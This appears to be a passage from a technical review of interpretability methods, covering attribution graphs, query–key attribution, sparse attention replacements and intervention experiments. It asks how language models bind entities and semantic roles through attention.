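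Another group of heads marks "Sally" as an aunt's name by carrying information from the first "Aunt" to features at "Sally" that mean "the last token was Aunt". These heads attend to "Aunt" mainly because "first name" features at "Sally" match "title preceding name" features at "Aunt". The extended analysis therefore covers both how "Sally" got this label and how later heads used it.

An explanation of role binding would need the same two parts, with "attacker" in place of "aunt". Labelling is easier in the aunt example, though, because "Aunt" comes directly before "Sally". In "The dog bit the man", the verb comes too late for the model to label "dog" as the attacker.

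A variant of the prompt uses "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". Two independent matches raise the attention score. "Mary" features at the reading position match "token after Mary" features, and aunt-or-uncle features match each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, contribute little. Kamath and colleagues call this account a dramatic oversimplification because several other kinds of match also contribute. If a model selects entities by role with similar redundancy, it could still answer correctly after one role feature is removed.

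The frozen graph contained more of the computation for a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small). Haiku answers "grand" (big), and the graph shows features for "small" feeding features for "large", but not what triggered the reversal. The extended analysis showed that a limited set of heads carries these edges and that "opposite" features at the reading position help direct their attention. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model began offering synonyms of "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Picking out the dog after "attacker" and the man after "victim" would be a similar kind of choice, because the correct answer from the same sentence depends on a word in the query.

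### A multiple-choice question

The other published failure involved a question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. In the frozen graph, the answer comes from a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)" and from a direct path between the letter B in the question and the letter B in the output. The graph doesn't show why the model copied from option B rather than A or C.

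Ameisen and colleagues investigated further by hand and found three features that seem to be active on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features are crucial to the answer. The researchers suspected that the features attract attention to the correct option but could not confirm this from the graph. They also mentioned binding IDs, which would let the model match the letter B with "1945" and attend directly back to the letter.

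QK attributions supported the explanation based on "correct answer" features. The heads that carry the answer generally tend to attend to tokens with these features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues then weakened the features over option B and, in some runs, added them over option A or option C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism.

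They were less able to explain where the "correct answer" features came from. The features seem to combine "1945" as the end of World War II with information about the war's end in the question, but error nodes hide the inputs from other positions. The extended graph therefore gives a better explanation of how the model selected option B than of how it marked that option as correct. A graph of a role-swapped pair could have the same gap. It might show that a head attends to the feature "the one who got bitten" without showing how the man's token got that feature.

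Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later tested the selection step on 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly under normal conditions. Attention was higher on the correct option, and interactions between "correct answer" features and features for needing to give an answer were far stronger than those between randomly chosen pairs. When a statement of harmful intent came before the question, a refusal feature lowered attention to the correct option, and the model often chose the wrong one. The selection mechanism therefore applies beyond the original question, and features can lower attention to an option as well as raise it.

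The heads turned out to do more than answer such questions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined one of them across a wide range of text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples that activated it most. In the cases the researchers analysed, the head matched features for "about to produce this kind of content" with features that mark content as relevant, then copied what was stored there. These cases included multiple-choice answers, the label in a sentiment-classification function, and a dialogue between two speakers. The researchers describe the head as helping to identify which entity the text is about to mention. They think it performs a single general function but are not fully convinced.

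A head like this could plausibly choose between "dog" and "man" after "The victim was the", though Luger and colleagues did not test it on semantic roles. If it does, the frozen graph would show the copied noun but omit the mark that made the noun relevant, as it did with option B.

The mark need not be on the noun. In the 129 questions, the researchers measured the heads' attention on the newline after each option. Luger and colleagues found a stranger example in a text about a trip to Zambia, where a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had written Zambia features at that position, and the later head read them through its keys. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A role could also be stored at an unexpected token, such as a full stop, so a researcher has to check the features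 at a position as well as the word.

### The yellow and red bananas

Kamath and colleagues also compared two prompts that differ in a single word. They asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and then changed "yellow" to "red". Haiku answered "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second.

The edges alone gave an incomplete explanation. In the yellow graph, "Yes" traces back to "correct answer" features and from there to a feature for plausible properties of things. In the red graph, "No" traces back to features for false statements about equalities and from there to a feature for discordant statements. The plausibility and discordance features are active only in their own prompts, but both receive much of their input from the word "banana", through "banana" features and generic ones such as "nouns after descriptors". These source features differ a little between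 the prompts, but not in a way that explains why one prompt activates plausibility and the other activates discordance.

Head loadings showed the missing difference. What the researchers call concordance heads carry the edge in the yellow prompt, and discordance heads carry it in the red prompt. Both sets compare the colour at the reading position with "banana" at the position they might attend to. Yellow and banana together raise the concordance heads' scores and lower the discordance heads' scores, while red and banana have the opposite effect. Each set then converts information from "banana" into a different kind of feature.

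In the yellow prompt, the researchers strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the query inputs of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also flip the answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several heads may each have to signal a match before the model accepts a statement, while a single mismatch can be enough to reject it.

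The same heads seem to check simple sums. When the researchers asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the concordance heads attended more strongly from "23" to "5". When they changed the 5 to a 6, the discordance heads did so instead. They found no clear evidence in either the banana prompts or the sums that the model first worked out the correct answer and then compared it with the one in the prompt.

The two banana prompts are the closest published analogue to a role-swapped pair. They contain nearly the same source features, but the model has to represent different relations between those features. The difference lies in which heads carry the information, as with head 1 and head 2 in example B. The banana graphs contain features that respond to this difference, but without the head loadings nobody could see what had activated them.

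The analogy has limits. The two prompts of a role-swapped pair contain the same words, with no difference like the one between "yellow" and "red". The model also learned in training that bananas are yellow, but only the sentence determines who bit whom. A head that checks whether two things go together would be little help, because a dog, a man and biting go together in both sentences. To bind the roles, the model needs a match that depends on word order or grammar.

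Plausibility could even confound a test of role binding. Dogs bite people more often than people bite dogs, so a feature for discordant statements might be active only in "man bites dog". The two graphs would then differ even if neither represented who was the agent. A better pair would use nouns equally plausible in both roles, as in "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse".

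### What the extension leaves out

QK attributions explain the score of one position at a time, but after softmax, the attention a position gets depends on the scores of all the positions. In the made-up variant of example A, the dog scores 4 and the man scores 1, so the dog gets 0.95 of the attention that goes to the two nouns. If the man also scored 4, the dog would get only 0.5, although its score and attributions would be the same. The 1 point that the bias adds for any noun doesn't affect this split, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A researcher studying roles should therefore compare the attributions at the two nouns and look for pairs of features whose contributions differ.

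Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory effects that matter, so someone has to search for them by hand. The problem remained in May 2026, when Luger and colleagues wrote that they would miss logic based on competition between positions because they had only studied pairs of positions one at a time. They give the example of a head that attends to A if it is present and otherwise to B. A model could use a rule like this to find the agent of a sentence, by attending to the noun after "by" if there is one and otherwise to the subject.

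Word order poses another difficulty because many models use rotary position embeddings, which adjust each query and key according to its token's position. The attention score then depends on positional information that isn't in the residual stream, so no feature represents it. Suppose a head at the full stop favours the more distant of two nouns. It would attend to the dog in "The dog bit the man." and to the man in "The man bit the dog." The attributions would show the same "dog" feature contributing more in the first sentence than in the second, but no feature would explain the difference. Kamath and colleagues say that the basic approach extends to all common types of attention, but their analysis of "Aunt Sally" leaves out position, which they acknowledge would probably matter if the text named several people with titles.

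The dictionary's errors also enter the attention scores. In the multiple-choice experiments, Anthropic found error terms that interacted with the refusal feature in ways its researchers had not fully explained.

A single head may also not be the right unit to examine. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature in their multi-token transcoders to one head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the accuracy of the unrestricted version. They took this as evidence that models spread some attention behaviours across several heads. Luger and colleagues suspect the same but had no confirmed example in a real language model. If role binding works this way, each head's attributions could look unremarkable even though the heads together select the right noun.

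### The search for a role-swapped pair

Kamath and colleagues listed entity binding among the applications they hoped to study next. A search of preprints and the web in October 2026 found no later attribution graph of a role-swapped pair, whether attention was frozen or explained. The search was small and could have missed one in an appendix or among the graphs users made with public tools.

The nearest results address parts of the question:

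- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares graphs for different entities and identifies the features that two graphs share. It uses the term "scaffold" for features that have the same label in both. Such a comparison would suit role-swapped sentences, but it needs to keep track of positions, since both sentences contain the same entities.
- *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests SAE features against combinations of a word and a grammatical position, such as "actor" as the subject. For language models, it takes the representation at the full stop, where example B also places its features. It doesn't trace how the model builds these features.
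- Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, study how models update bindings when entities swap attributes. They identify a compact circuit of attention heads through causal interventions, without drawing an attribution graph.
- Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, break the QK circuit into a few interpretable components, including some that are involved in binding. The results concern attention scores, and a graph would still have to connect them to the model's answer.

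The tools for a direct test are available. Anthropic has released an open-source library that generates attribution graphs on popular open-weight models for prompts the user chooses. Neuronpedia, a website with an interface for such graphs, can also add attention nodes with query–key tracing to graphs of Qwen3-1.7B. A researcher could write active and passive sentences for both assignments of the roles, follow each with a question about the agent, and trace the difference between the two nouns' scores. If a role feature appeared to guide attention, the researcher could check this as in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, by changing that feature only in the key inputs of the heads that select the answer.

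Without such a test, we can't tell from the published cases how often frozen graphs recover roles. Ameisen and colleagues favoured prompts on which their method worked well, and Kamath and colleagues favoured prompts that needed an explanation of attention, so the number of successes in either paper is weak evidence of how often the graphs would succeed on ordinary text. The July cases all come from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and most rest on one or two prompts.

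A convincing explanation of what a head does on one prompt may not hold for other prompts. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions on individual examples suggested that it did so for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried each year in the same sentence, they found that the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed.

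They got a clearer result by writing 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, another head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. The same head was much harder to describe on ordinary text, because some of the examples that activated it had nothing to do with places.

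## Other graph methods that explain attention

Several other methods try to explain attention patterns, and they are easiest to compare on a task whose mechanism researchers already know. The usual choice is indirect object identification (IOI). In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to continue with "Mary", the recipient. Kevin Wang and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 small's attention heads to work out how it does this (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). They didn't use sparse dictionaries, so their account is an independent check on methods that do.

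### The known circuit

GPT-2 small detects which name occurs twice and copies the other one. Four groups of heads do much of the work:

- Previous-token heads record at each word which word came before it.
- Induction heads act at the second "John". They use the earlier "John" to bring back information about what followed it.
- S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) carry this information from the second "John" to the final word, "to".
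- Name-mover heads attend from "to" to one of the names and copy it to the output.

The model selects the recipient in the step between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries by adding to the vector at "to". The name movers then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", so the S-inhibition heads affect the answer mainly by changing where other heads attend.

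### The same task in a frozen graph

If this prompt ended in "Mary gave a drink to" instead, the answer would be "John". The two prompts are identical up to the giver's name, so under the causal mask, all the vectors at the first "Mary" and at the first "John" are the same in both prompts. A name mover therefore has the same two names to copy from, and only its attention weights can explain why it copies a different one.

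A frozen graph of the first prompt would have a strong edge from "Mary" to the output "Mary", and a graph of the second would have a strong edge from "John" to the output "John". The graphs would distinguish the prompts but wouldn't show why the model chose each name. Even if a feature at "to" recorded the repeated name, the graph would have no edge for its effect on the name movers' queries. The second "John" could therefore look almost irrelevant in the graph, even though it determines the answer.

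The second "John" would keep an edge to the output if some head promoted or suppressed the name directly. Otherwise, this case is the same as example A, but in a trained model and with the deciding information in the query rather than on the nouns.

### A linear graph with query–key analysis

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presented a way to recover this step a year before Kamath and colleagues published their extension. The method first builds a linear graph with attention held fixed, then splits the scores behind the graph's most important attention weights into pairs of features, as QK attribution does. It traces those features back through the linear graph and can repeat the process for any attention weights along the path.

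Some graph methods use transcoders for the MLP layers and sparse autoencoders for the output of each attention layer, so their graphs can include markers that attention heads write.

Ge and colleagues examined GPT-2 small on both orders of the names. They describe the mechanism for prompts where the recipient comes second, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to".

(1) "Mary" comes straight after "and", so a feature at "Mary" marks her as the second of two linked entities.

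(2) At the second "John", an induction head matches the two mentions of John and attends to the "and" that followed the first. A feature at the second "John" then encodes that "and" came after the first mention.

(3) Another head carries this information to "to", where it activates a feature for retrieving the entity after "and".

(4) A name mover matches that feature with the one at "Mary", attends to her and copies her name.

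A frozen graph could show most of the features in this account, but not the match in step 4 that selects "Mary".

The model can't use the same method when the recipient comes first, because the vector at "Mary" can't reflect an "and" that comes later. Instead, "Mary" activates a feature for the first mention of a seemingly important person or object. The features at "to" then direct the name mover to that entity. This method is less precise, since another important name earlier in the text could attract the same attention. Ge and colleagues consider the behaviour reasonable because that name could also be a correct answer.

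The heads in these accounts largely match those on the 2022 map, which is good evidence that the method finds the right parts of the model. The explanations of individual features rest on two prompts, and Ge and colleagues call their interpretation non-rigorous. Their numerical test measures how much of the output a graph accounts for when attention is held fixed. It can confirm that the model copied "Mary", but it doesn't test the explanation of why a head attended to that name.

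The method also loses information. The dictionaries for attention output explain 79–82% of the variance in the three layers that contain the S-inhibition heads and name movers. Ge and colleagues remove the error terms from the graph because nobody can interpret them.

It also produces many feature pairs. The average numbers of active features in all the layers before the name movers add up to about 1,360 at each position, so a single attention score could involve about 1.8 million pairs. Ge and colleagues read only the largest contributions, so a role that the model spreads over many small ones would be easy to miss.

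### A repeated name is not a role

In the indirect object identification (IOI) sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the giver and Mary is the recipient, but a model can complete the sentence by copying the name that occurs only once. The same rule works for "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by", where Mary is the giver. A circuit that follows this rule would output the right name in both sentences without representing who gives and who receives.

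Ge and colleagues compared two prompts that give more direct evidence. Mary is the recipient in both, and only the order of the names changes. This makes them a control like the passive sentences described earlier, because a feature that means "recipient" should appear in both circuits. But Ge and colleagues report that the two circuits consist of completely different features. The features they describe concern name order, such as "the name after *and*".

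On this evidence, GPT-2 small selects the recipient without using a feature for the role. It is a small model from 2019, and larger models may well use roles where it relies on word order. To find out, researchers would need prompts that mention both names equally often, as in "Mary gave John a drink. The one who received the drink was".

IOI is still a good test of whether a method can explain selection. The model has to choose between two names that it could copy equally well, and a word elsewhere in the prompt determines the choice. A method that can't show why a name mover attends less to "John" is unlikely to show why a head attends to the dog after "attacker" and the man after "victim".

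### Splitting attention into smaller heads

Experiments by Jermyn and colleagues suggested that some attention behaviour may be spread across several heads. To address this, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), a trained substitute for each attention layer. Lorsa has thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at each token. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads in each layer, with 64 active at a time.

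A Lorsa head writes in only one direction, so its output at each position is a single number, much like the activation of a feature:

- activation at q = Σₖ attn(q, k) × (value vector · x(k))

A researcher can treat an attention head as a node and trace its attention scores to pairs of features. For example, one Lorsa head helps to predict "you" after a word that "you" followed earlier in the text, such as "thank". The head's query responds to "thank" at the current position, and its key responds to features at the earlier "you" that record "thank" as the previous word. Two of the model's original heads share this behaviour almost equally, and Lorsa combines it into one head. He and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of their Lorsa heads combine the behaviour of several original heads.

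In IOI, this kind of analysis could in principle show how the query at "to" matches the features at "Mary". He and colleagues found Lorsa versions of name movers, and a head that attends to the previous subject and suppresses its name in the output. But their early attempts to find Lorsa heads that affect the queries or keys of later ones failed. S-inhibition heads influence name movers in this way, so the work shows which heads copy the name but not yet how the model selects it.

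In the conference version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced all the layers of a toy transformer with sparse components and report finding clean circuits that run through the whole model. It is not yet clear whether this works for a model that has learned to understand sentences.

Lorsa heads are also not fully independent, because groups of them share a QK circuit. He and colleagues chose to share full-sized circuits because accuracy dropped when they used smaller ones. In Pythia-160M, 64 heads share each circuit, so they have the same attention pattern. A head that copies the agent and a head that copies the patient would have to be in different groups, unless both heads attended to both nouns and differed only in what they read from them.

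### Complete replacement models

A complete replacement model has sparse substitutes for both the attention layers (Lorsa) and the MLP layers (transcoders). The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built one for Qwen3-1.7B. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that it had been added to Neuronpedia, where its Lorsa heads are the attention nodes mentioned earlier. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists a first-layer Lorsa dictionary whose label suggests 16,000 heads, with 64 active per token.

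For each Lorsa node, the interface lists the features that contribute most to its attention, both individually and as pairs of query and key features. The pairs matter most for roles, because a large individual contribution from an agent feature at "dog" may only mean that the head attends to agents in general. If the contribution comes mostly from a pair with "asking about the attacker", the head attends to "dog" because of the question.

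Complete replacement models therefore seem well suited to showing how a model selects the entity that fills a role. But the announcement illustrates the tool with a factual question about Dallas and Austin, not a binding task. It also doesn't report the reconstruction error, which comes from both sets of substitutes.

As with transcoders alone, these errors can compound from layer to layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how closely a transcoder imitates one MLP layer (reconstruction) from how closely the model's predictions match the original's when every MLP layer has a substitute (replacement). Transcoders had reconstruction errors within the range of those for sparse versions of the model's own neurons, but replacing every MLP layer with transcoders changed the model's predictions substantially more.

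Using a different dictionary may not help much. He et al. found that Lorsa and sparse autoencoders trained on the same attention layer tend to make larger errors on the same tokens, and that the directions of their errors are related. If one of them captures a role poorly, the other may well do so too.

### Training the model to use less attention

Another approach changes the model until its attention is simple enough to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds a binary gate to every connection between two positions in a head. Training penalises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss near a target. The sparse version of GPT-2 uses only 0.22% of its possible connections. Its target loss was 3.50, compared with a loss of 3.48 for the original model.

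This makes it much easier to find which heads carry an edge. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carry 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. All five read from "large" and write directly to the final position. Because closed gates contribute exactly zero, analyzing a whole graph takes minutes instead of hours.

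The researchers could then trace what determined the heads' queries and keys. Features for "opposite" and "large" mainly affected the keys, while features for bracketed tokens mainly affected the queries. The method therefore explains why the heads attended to "large". In Haiku's French version of this task, "opposite" features acted through the queries instead, so models can apparently use the same word to direct attention in different ways.

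The evaluation tasks included IOI, number comparison and code. Across the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections to account for 90% of the preference for the correct answer. Smaller circuits should make the selection of "Mary" easier to trace. But the detailed query and key analysis covers the "opposite" prompt, not the IOI prompts.

The drawback of sparse training is that the graph explains an altered model. The sparse and original models have nearly the same loss, but the training may have removed redundant mechanisms or moved computations to different heads. If the original model uses both word order and a role feature to find the agent, the sparse model might keep only one of them. A researcher could test for this by finding the important features in the sparse model and intervening on their counterparts in the original.

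The method is also hard to scale. The researchers made a sparse version of OLMo-7B, which has seven billion parameters, but training cross-layer transcoders for it required too much compute, so their attribution graphs cover only GPT-2.

### Tracing the causes of attention

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method for explaining why a particular head attends from one position to another. ACC++ needs neither replacement models nor retraining.

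(1) It splits the head's combined query and key weights into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. The attention score is a sum over these pairs:

- score(q, k) = Σᵢ σᵢ × (x(q) · uᵢ) × (vᵢ · x(k))

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the two directions and σᵢ is the strength of the pair.

(2) It splits the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers. The component of one output along one direction is a candidate "signal".

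(3) It estimates how much each signal affects the attention weight after softmax.

The method removes the most important signals one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the graph, and the method repeats the analysis for the attention heads that produced them.

This avoids most of the pairwise complexity. A name mover in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has about 118 earlier components and 64 pairs of directions, which gives roughly 7,500 candidate signals on each side, compared with the 1.8 million feature pairs estimated above.

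Step 3 also accounts for competition between positions. In the earlier example, the dog scores 4 and the man 1, and the match with the agent feature supplies the 3-point difference. Franco and colleagues measure importance with integrated gradients, which add up a signal's effect as all the scores rise together from zero to their final values. The match gets 0.45, the difference between an even split and the dog's final weight of 0.95. The bias shared by both nouns gets zero. The slope at the final scores, which was misleading in example A, would give the match only 0.14.

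Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on IOI in three models. The graphs for GPT-2 small had 85 nodes and 154 edges on average, and those for the larger Gemma-2 2B had 87 nodes and 215 edges. Removing some of the signals often measurably affected the model's answer while barely changing the residual stream, which suggests that the signals help select the name.

The method shows the step that a frozen graph leaves out. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair. Another head writes the same description at "to", and a name mover attends to "Kelly" because the two descriptions match. Ge and colleagues gave a very similar explanation for the same order of names, although their method divides the model into different units. When the recipient is named first, the descriptions are vaguer, such as a token that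 completes a structure or sequence.

Again, the signals track the order of the names, not the role of recipient. Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits for many prompts by similarity. The GPT-2 small circuits split cleanly by which name came first, while the Pythia-160M circuits grouped mainly by wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. A difference between the graphs of two role-swapped sentences could therefore reflect order or wording, so a test of roles needs several wordings for each role assignment.

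Interpreting the signals is harder than finding them. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the text that activated it most, then checked whether a language-model judge matched the description to such text more often than to random text. By this measure, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A graph of a larger model might therefore correctly identify the signal that selects the agent without anyone being able to tell that it represents the agent.

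ACC++ also does not trace what caused an MLP layer to produce a signal. Suppose an MLP layer combines "dog is the subject" with "active verb" and writes "dog is the agent", which a later head uses to select the dog. ACC++ could show that this signal attracted the head's attention, but not how the model arrived at it. To trace that, a researcher could use ACC++ to find the MLP layer that produced the signal, look for a transcoder feature there that writes in the same direction, and follow that feature's inputs in an ordinary attribution graph.

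## Intervention experiments on how models bind entities

A frozen-attention graph can show a role that a model carries as content (example B), but not one that only steers attention (example A). Researchers can test which of these a trained model does by editing its activations and checking whether its answer or its attention changes. Most experiments of this type concern which person goes with which city, drink or box, rather than who did what to whom. None of them used an attribution graph, so any claim about what a graph would show in each case is an inference from the method's algebra.

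### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, worked mainly with LLaMA-30b, a language model from Meta. They gave it texts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", followed by the same sentence about Bob and Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to keep the two pairs apart. They proposed that it does this with binding IDs, which are vectors that mark the members of a pair as belonging together:

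- activation at a person = vector for the name + ID vector for that pair
- activation at a country = vector for the country + ID vector for that pair

Each ID has one form for people and another for countries. To answer the question, the model looks up the country whose ID matches the person's.

If this is right, the activations at "France" should contain the country and its ID but nothing about Alice. Feng and Steinhardt replaced those activations with ones from the same place in a text about other people and countries. The model then paired Alice with the new country, as predicted. They also altered the position embeddings so that the two names appeared to have swapped places. This made almost no difference, so the ID is not simply the token's position.

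In a more direct test, Feng and Steinhardt edited the IDs themselves. They averaged the difference between activations at the second and first countries over 500 samples, which cancels out the particular countries and leaves the difference between the IDs. They added this vector at the first country and subtracted it at the second, then did the same for the people. The table gives the model's accuracy, measured against the original text.

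| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same size | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

Swapping one set of IDs reversed the pairs, and swapping both sets restored them. This is strong evidence that the model uses the IDs, because the words in the text never changed.

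Binding IDs also carry over between tasks to some extent. In a version with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with ones from other tasks. IDs from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the task's own IDs and 0.31 (about chance) for random directions. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tried from the LLaMA and Pythia families.

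They speculated that attention heads compare the IDs but did not test this. However, their finding that IDs are simply added to the content makes attention the likely route. Suppose a head at the end of the question gives a weight of α to the first country and β to the second, and let Δ be the difference between the countries' IDs. If attention stays fixed, swapping the IDs changes the head's output by

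- (α − β) × OV Δ

This change is the same whichever countries the text mentions, so it can't by itself turn "Bangkok" into "Paris". If the head attends to both countries equally, the output doesn't change, because the sum of two countries and two IDs is the same however they are paired. To preserve the pairing, the head has to pick out one of the two tokens, and only its attention pattern can do that.

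An MLP layer could avoid the problem by forming a joint feature at the country, such as "France, in the first pair", before any head copies it. The edit's success suggests that such features matter little here. It reversed nearly every answer, although it adds the same average vector for every country and so would be a poor way to switch joint features.

A frozen graph of the question about Bob would therefore probably show a path from "Thailand" to "Bangkok", including the features that look up the capital. It would not show the match between IDs that led the model to Thailand. Repeating the ID swap with attention frozen would test this. If the IDs act only on attention scores, accuracy should stay near 0.99 instead of falling to zero.

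### A place in a list

In these texts the first person always goes with the first country, so an ID could record the pair or only its place in the list. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argued in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that it records the place, and called it an ordering ID. Their texts put seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and so on) and ended with "Box Z contains the".

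Dai and colleagues collected the activations of Llama2-7B at the box's letter in the final phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, one direction tracked the order of the boxes. They then moved the activation for Box Z along this direction in six steps. Instead of "coffee", the model answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". These are the other objects in list order, with one repeated and one missing. In their explanation, each place in the list occupies a range along the direction, so a step can fall short of the next range or jump over it.

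Adding filler such as "I will find out that" at the start shifted every token's position but had almost no effect on where the boxes fell along the direction. The direction therefore tracks order, not distance from the start of the text. More surprisingly, the order remained when Dai and colleagues rewrote the text so that it still mentioned the objects and boxes but no object was in a box. The direction mostly encodes order and carries little information about the relation "is in".

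This means a binding ID may record only that the coffee and Box Z both came first, not that the coffee is in Box Z. The model would still answer correctly as long as each item and its box have the same position in the list. An attribution graph could then contain a "first item" feature that determines the answer without representing the relation in question. The passive test guards against similarly mistaking a "first noun" feature for a role binding.

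A frozen graph might show part of the route. The edited token is "Z", but the answer comes after "contains the", so some head has to carry information from "Z" to the last word. If the head carries order information, its OV circuit could activate a feature at "the" that represents a question about the first box, and the graph would show an edge from "Z" to that feature. The model would then compare the feature with the list. If it does so only through attention scores, pruning removes the feature, as in example A.

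Whether this happens is unclear. Dai and colleagues examined activations in the question but not in the list, and they did not identify the circuit that uses the order. They also tested only questions about a box's contents, not about which box holds an object.

### Editing the keys

The best evidence that binding information acts through attention comes from Lee and colleagues, who edited only the keys of attention heads. They first had to find the relevant part of each key. Their method, contrastive covariance, compares query–key pairs that match in some property with pairs that don't:

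- ΔC = average of q kᵀ for matching pairs − average of q kᵀ for the others

Here q is the query, k is the key, and q kᵀ is a table of the product of every query component with every key component. Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out in ΔC. A singular value decomposition then splits ΔC into a few pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, along which a match raises the attention score.

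They checked the method on single attention heads they had trained on artificial data, where they knew the answer. It recovered the right number of dimensions for each property as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the properties. When it didn't, the head put properties in shared dimensions and the method could not separate them.

For language models, Lee and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts that each place nine objects in nine boxes and ask where one of them is. In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, they selected nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. They looked for two properties:

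- *Order.* The matching key belongs to the box with the same place in the list as the object in the question.
- *Identity.* They paired each prompt with a copy in which the object in question had changed, for example from jam to a pen, while its place in the list stayed the same.

Order usually took up two or three dimensions of a head's query–key space, and identity took up nine or ten. On 1,000 test prompts, Lee and colleagues swapped these components between the key of the correct box and the key of another box. Swapping either one alone moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. Lee and colleagues also report results for Qwen 3-4B.

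Softmax can produce this pattern from two signals of equal strength. Suppose matches in order and in identity each add 2 to a box's score. The correct box scores 4 and the other eight score 0, so the correct box gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 8) = 0.87 of the attention. Exchanging only the order signal between the correct box and a second box leaves both with a score of 2, so each gets 0.34. Exchanging the identity signal as well gives the second box 0.87.

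The edit doesn't change what the heads copy, so a frozen graph would predict no effect. As in example A, the graph would contain the edge from the correct box's letter to the answer, but not the order or identity information that directed the heads' attention to that letter. However, Lee and colleagues measured only where the heads attended, not whether the model's answer changed.

They also split attention scores into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder. In the example they show, identity contributed more than order, and the order component favoured a wrong box. A large remainder would mean that the head also uses something else, which the method can't identify because researchers have to choose the properties in advance.

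That requirement is not much of a drawback for semantic roles, since the property is known. A researcher could treat the noun that fills the role being studied as the matching key and the other noun as the mismatch. If the prompts included equal numbers of active and passive sentences, with each noun in each role equally often, word order and noun identity should cancel out. Any remaining subspace would be a good candidate for a role signal that steers attention.

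### Lookbacks

A model may need several of these matches in a row. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) describes a general pattern called a lookback, in which the model copies the same reference to two places. One copy, the address, sits on an earlier token next to some useful information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits on a later token. When the model needs the payload, a head matches the pointer in its query with the address in its key, and the head's OV circuit copies the payload to the later token.

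They studied short stories in which two characters each fill a different container with a different drink, unaware of what the other is doing. The question is what one character believes a container holds. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and used 80 stories per experiment, all of which the model answered correctly. On their account, the model finds the drink with two lookbacks:

In the binding lookback, each drink's token stores the ordering IDs of its character and container as an address. The payload is the drink's own ordering ID, such as "first drink". The character and container in the question supply the pointer, and an attention head copies the drink's ordering ID to the final token.

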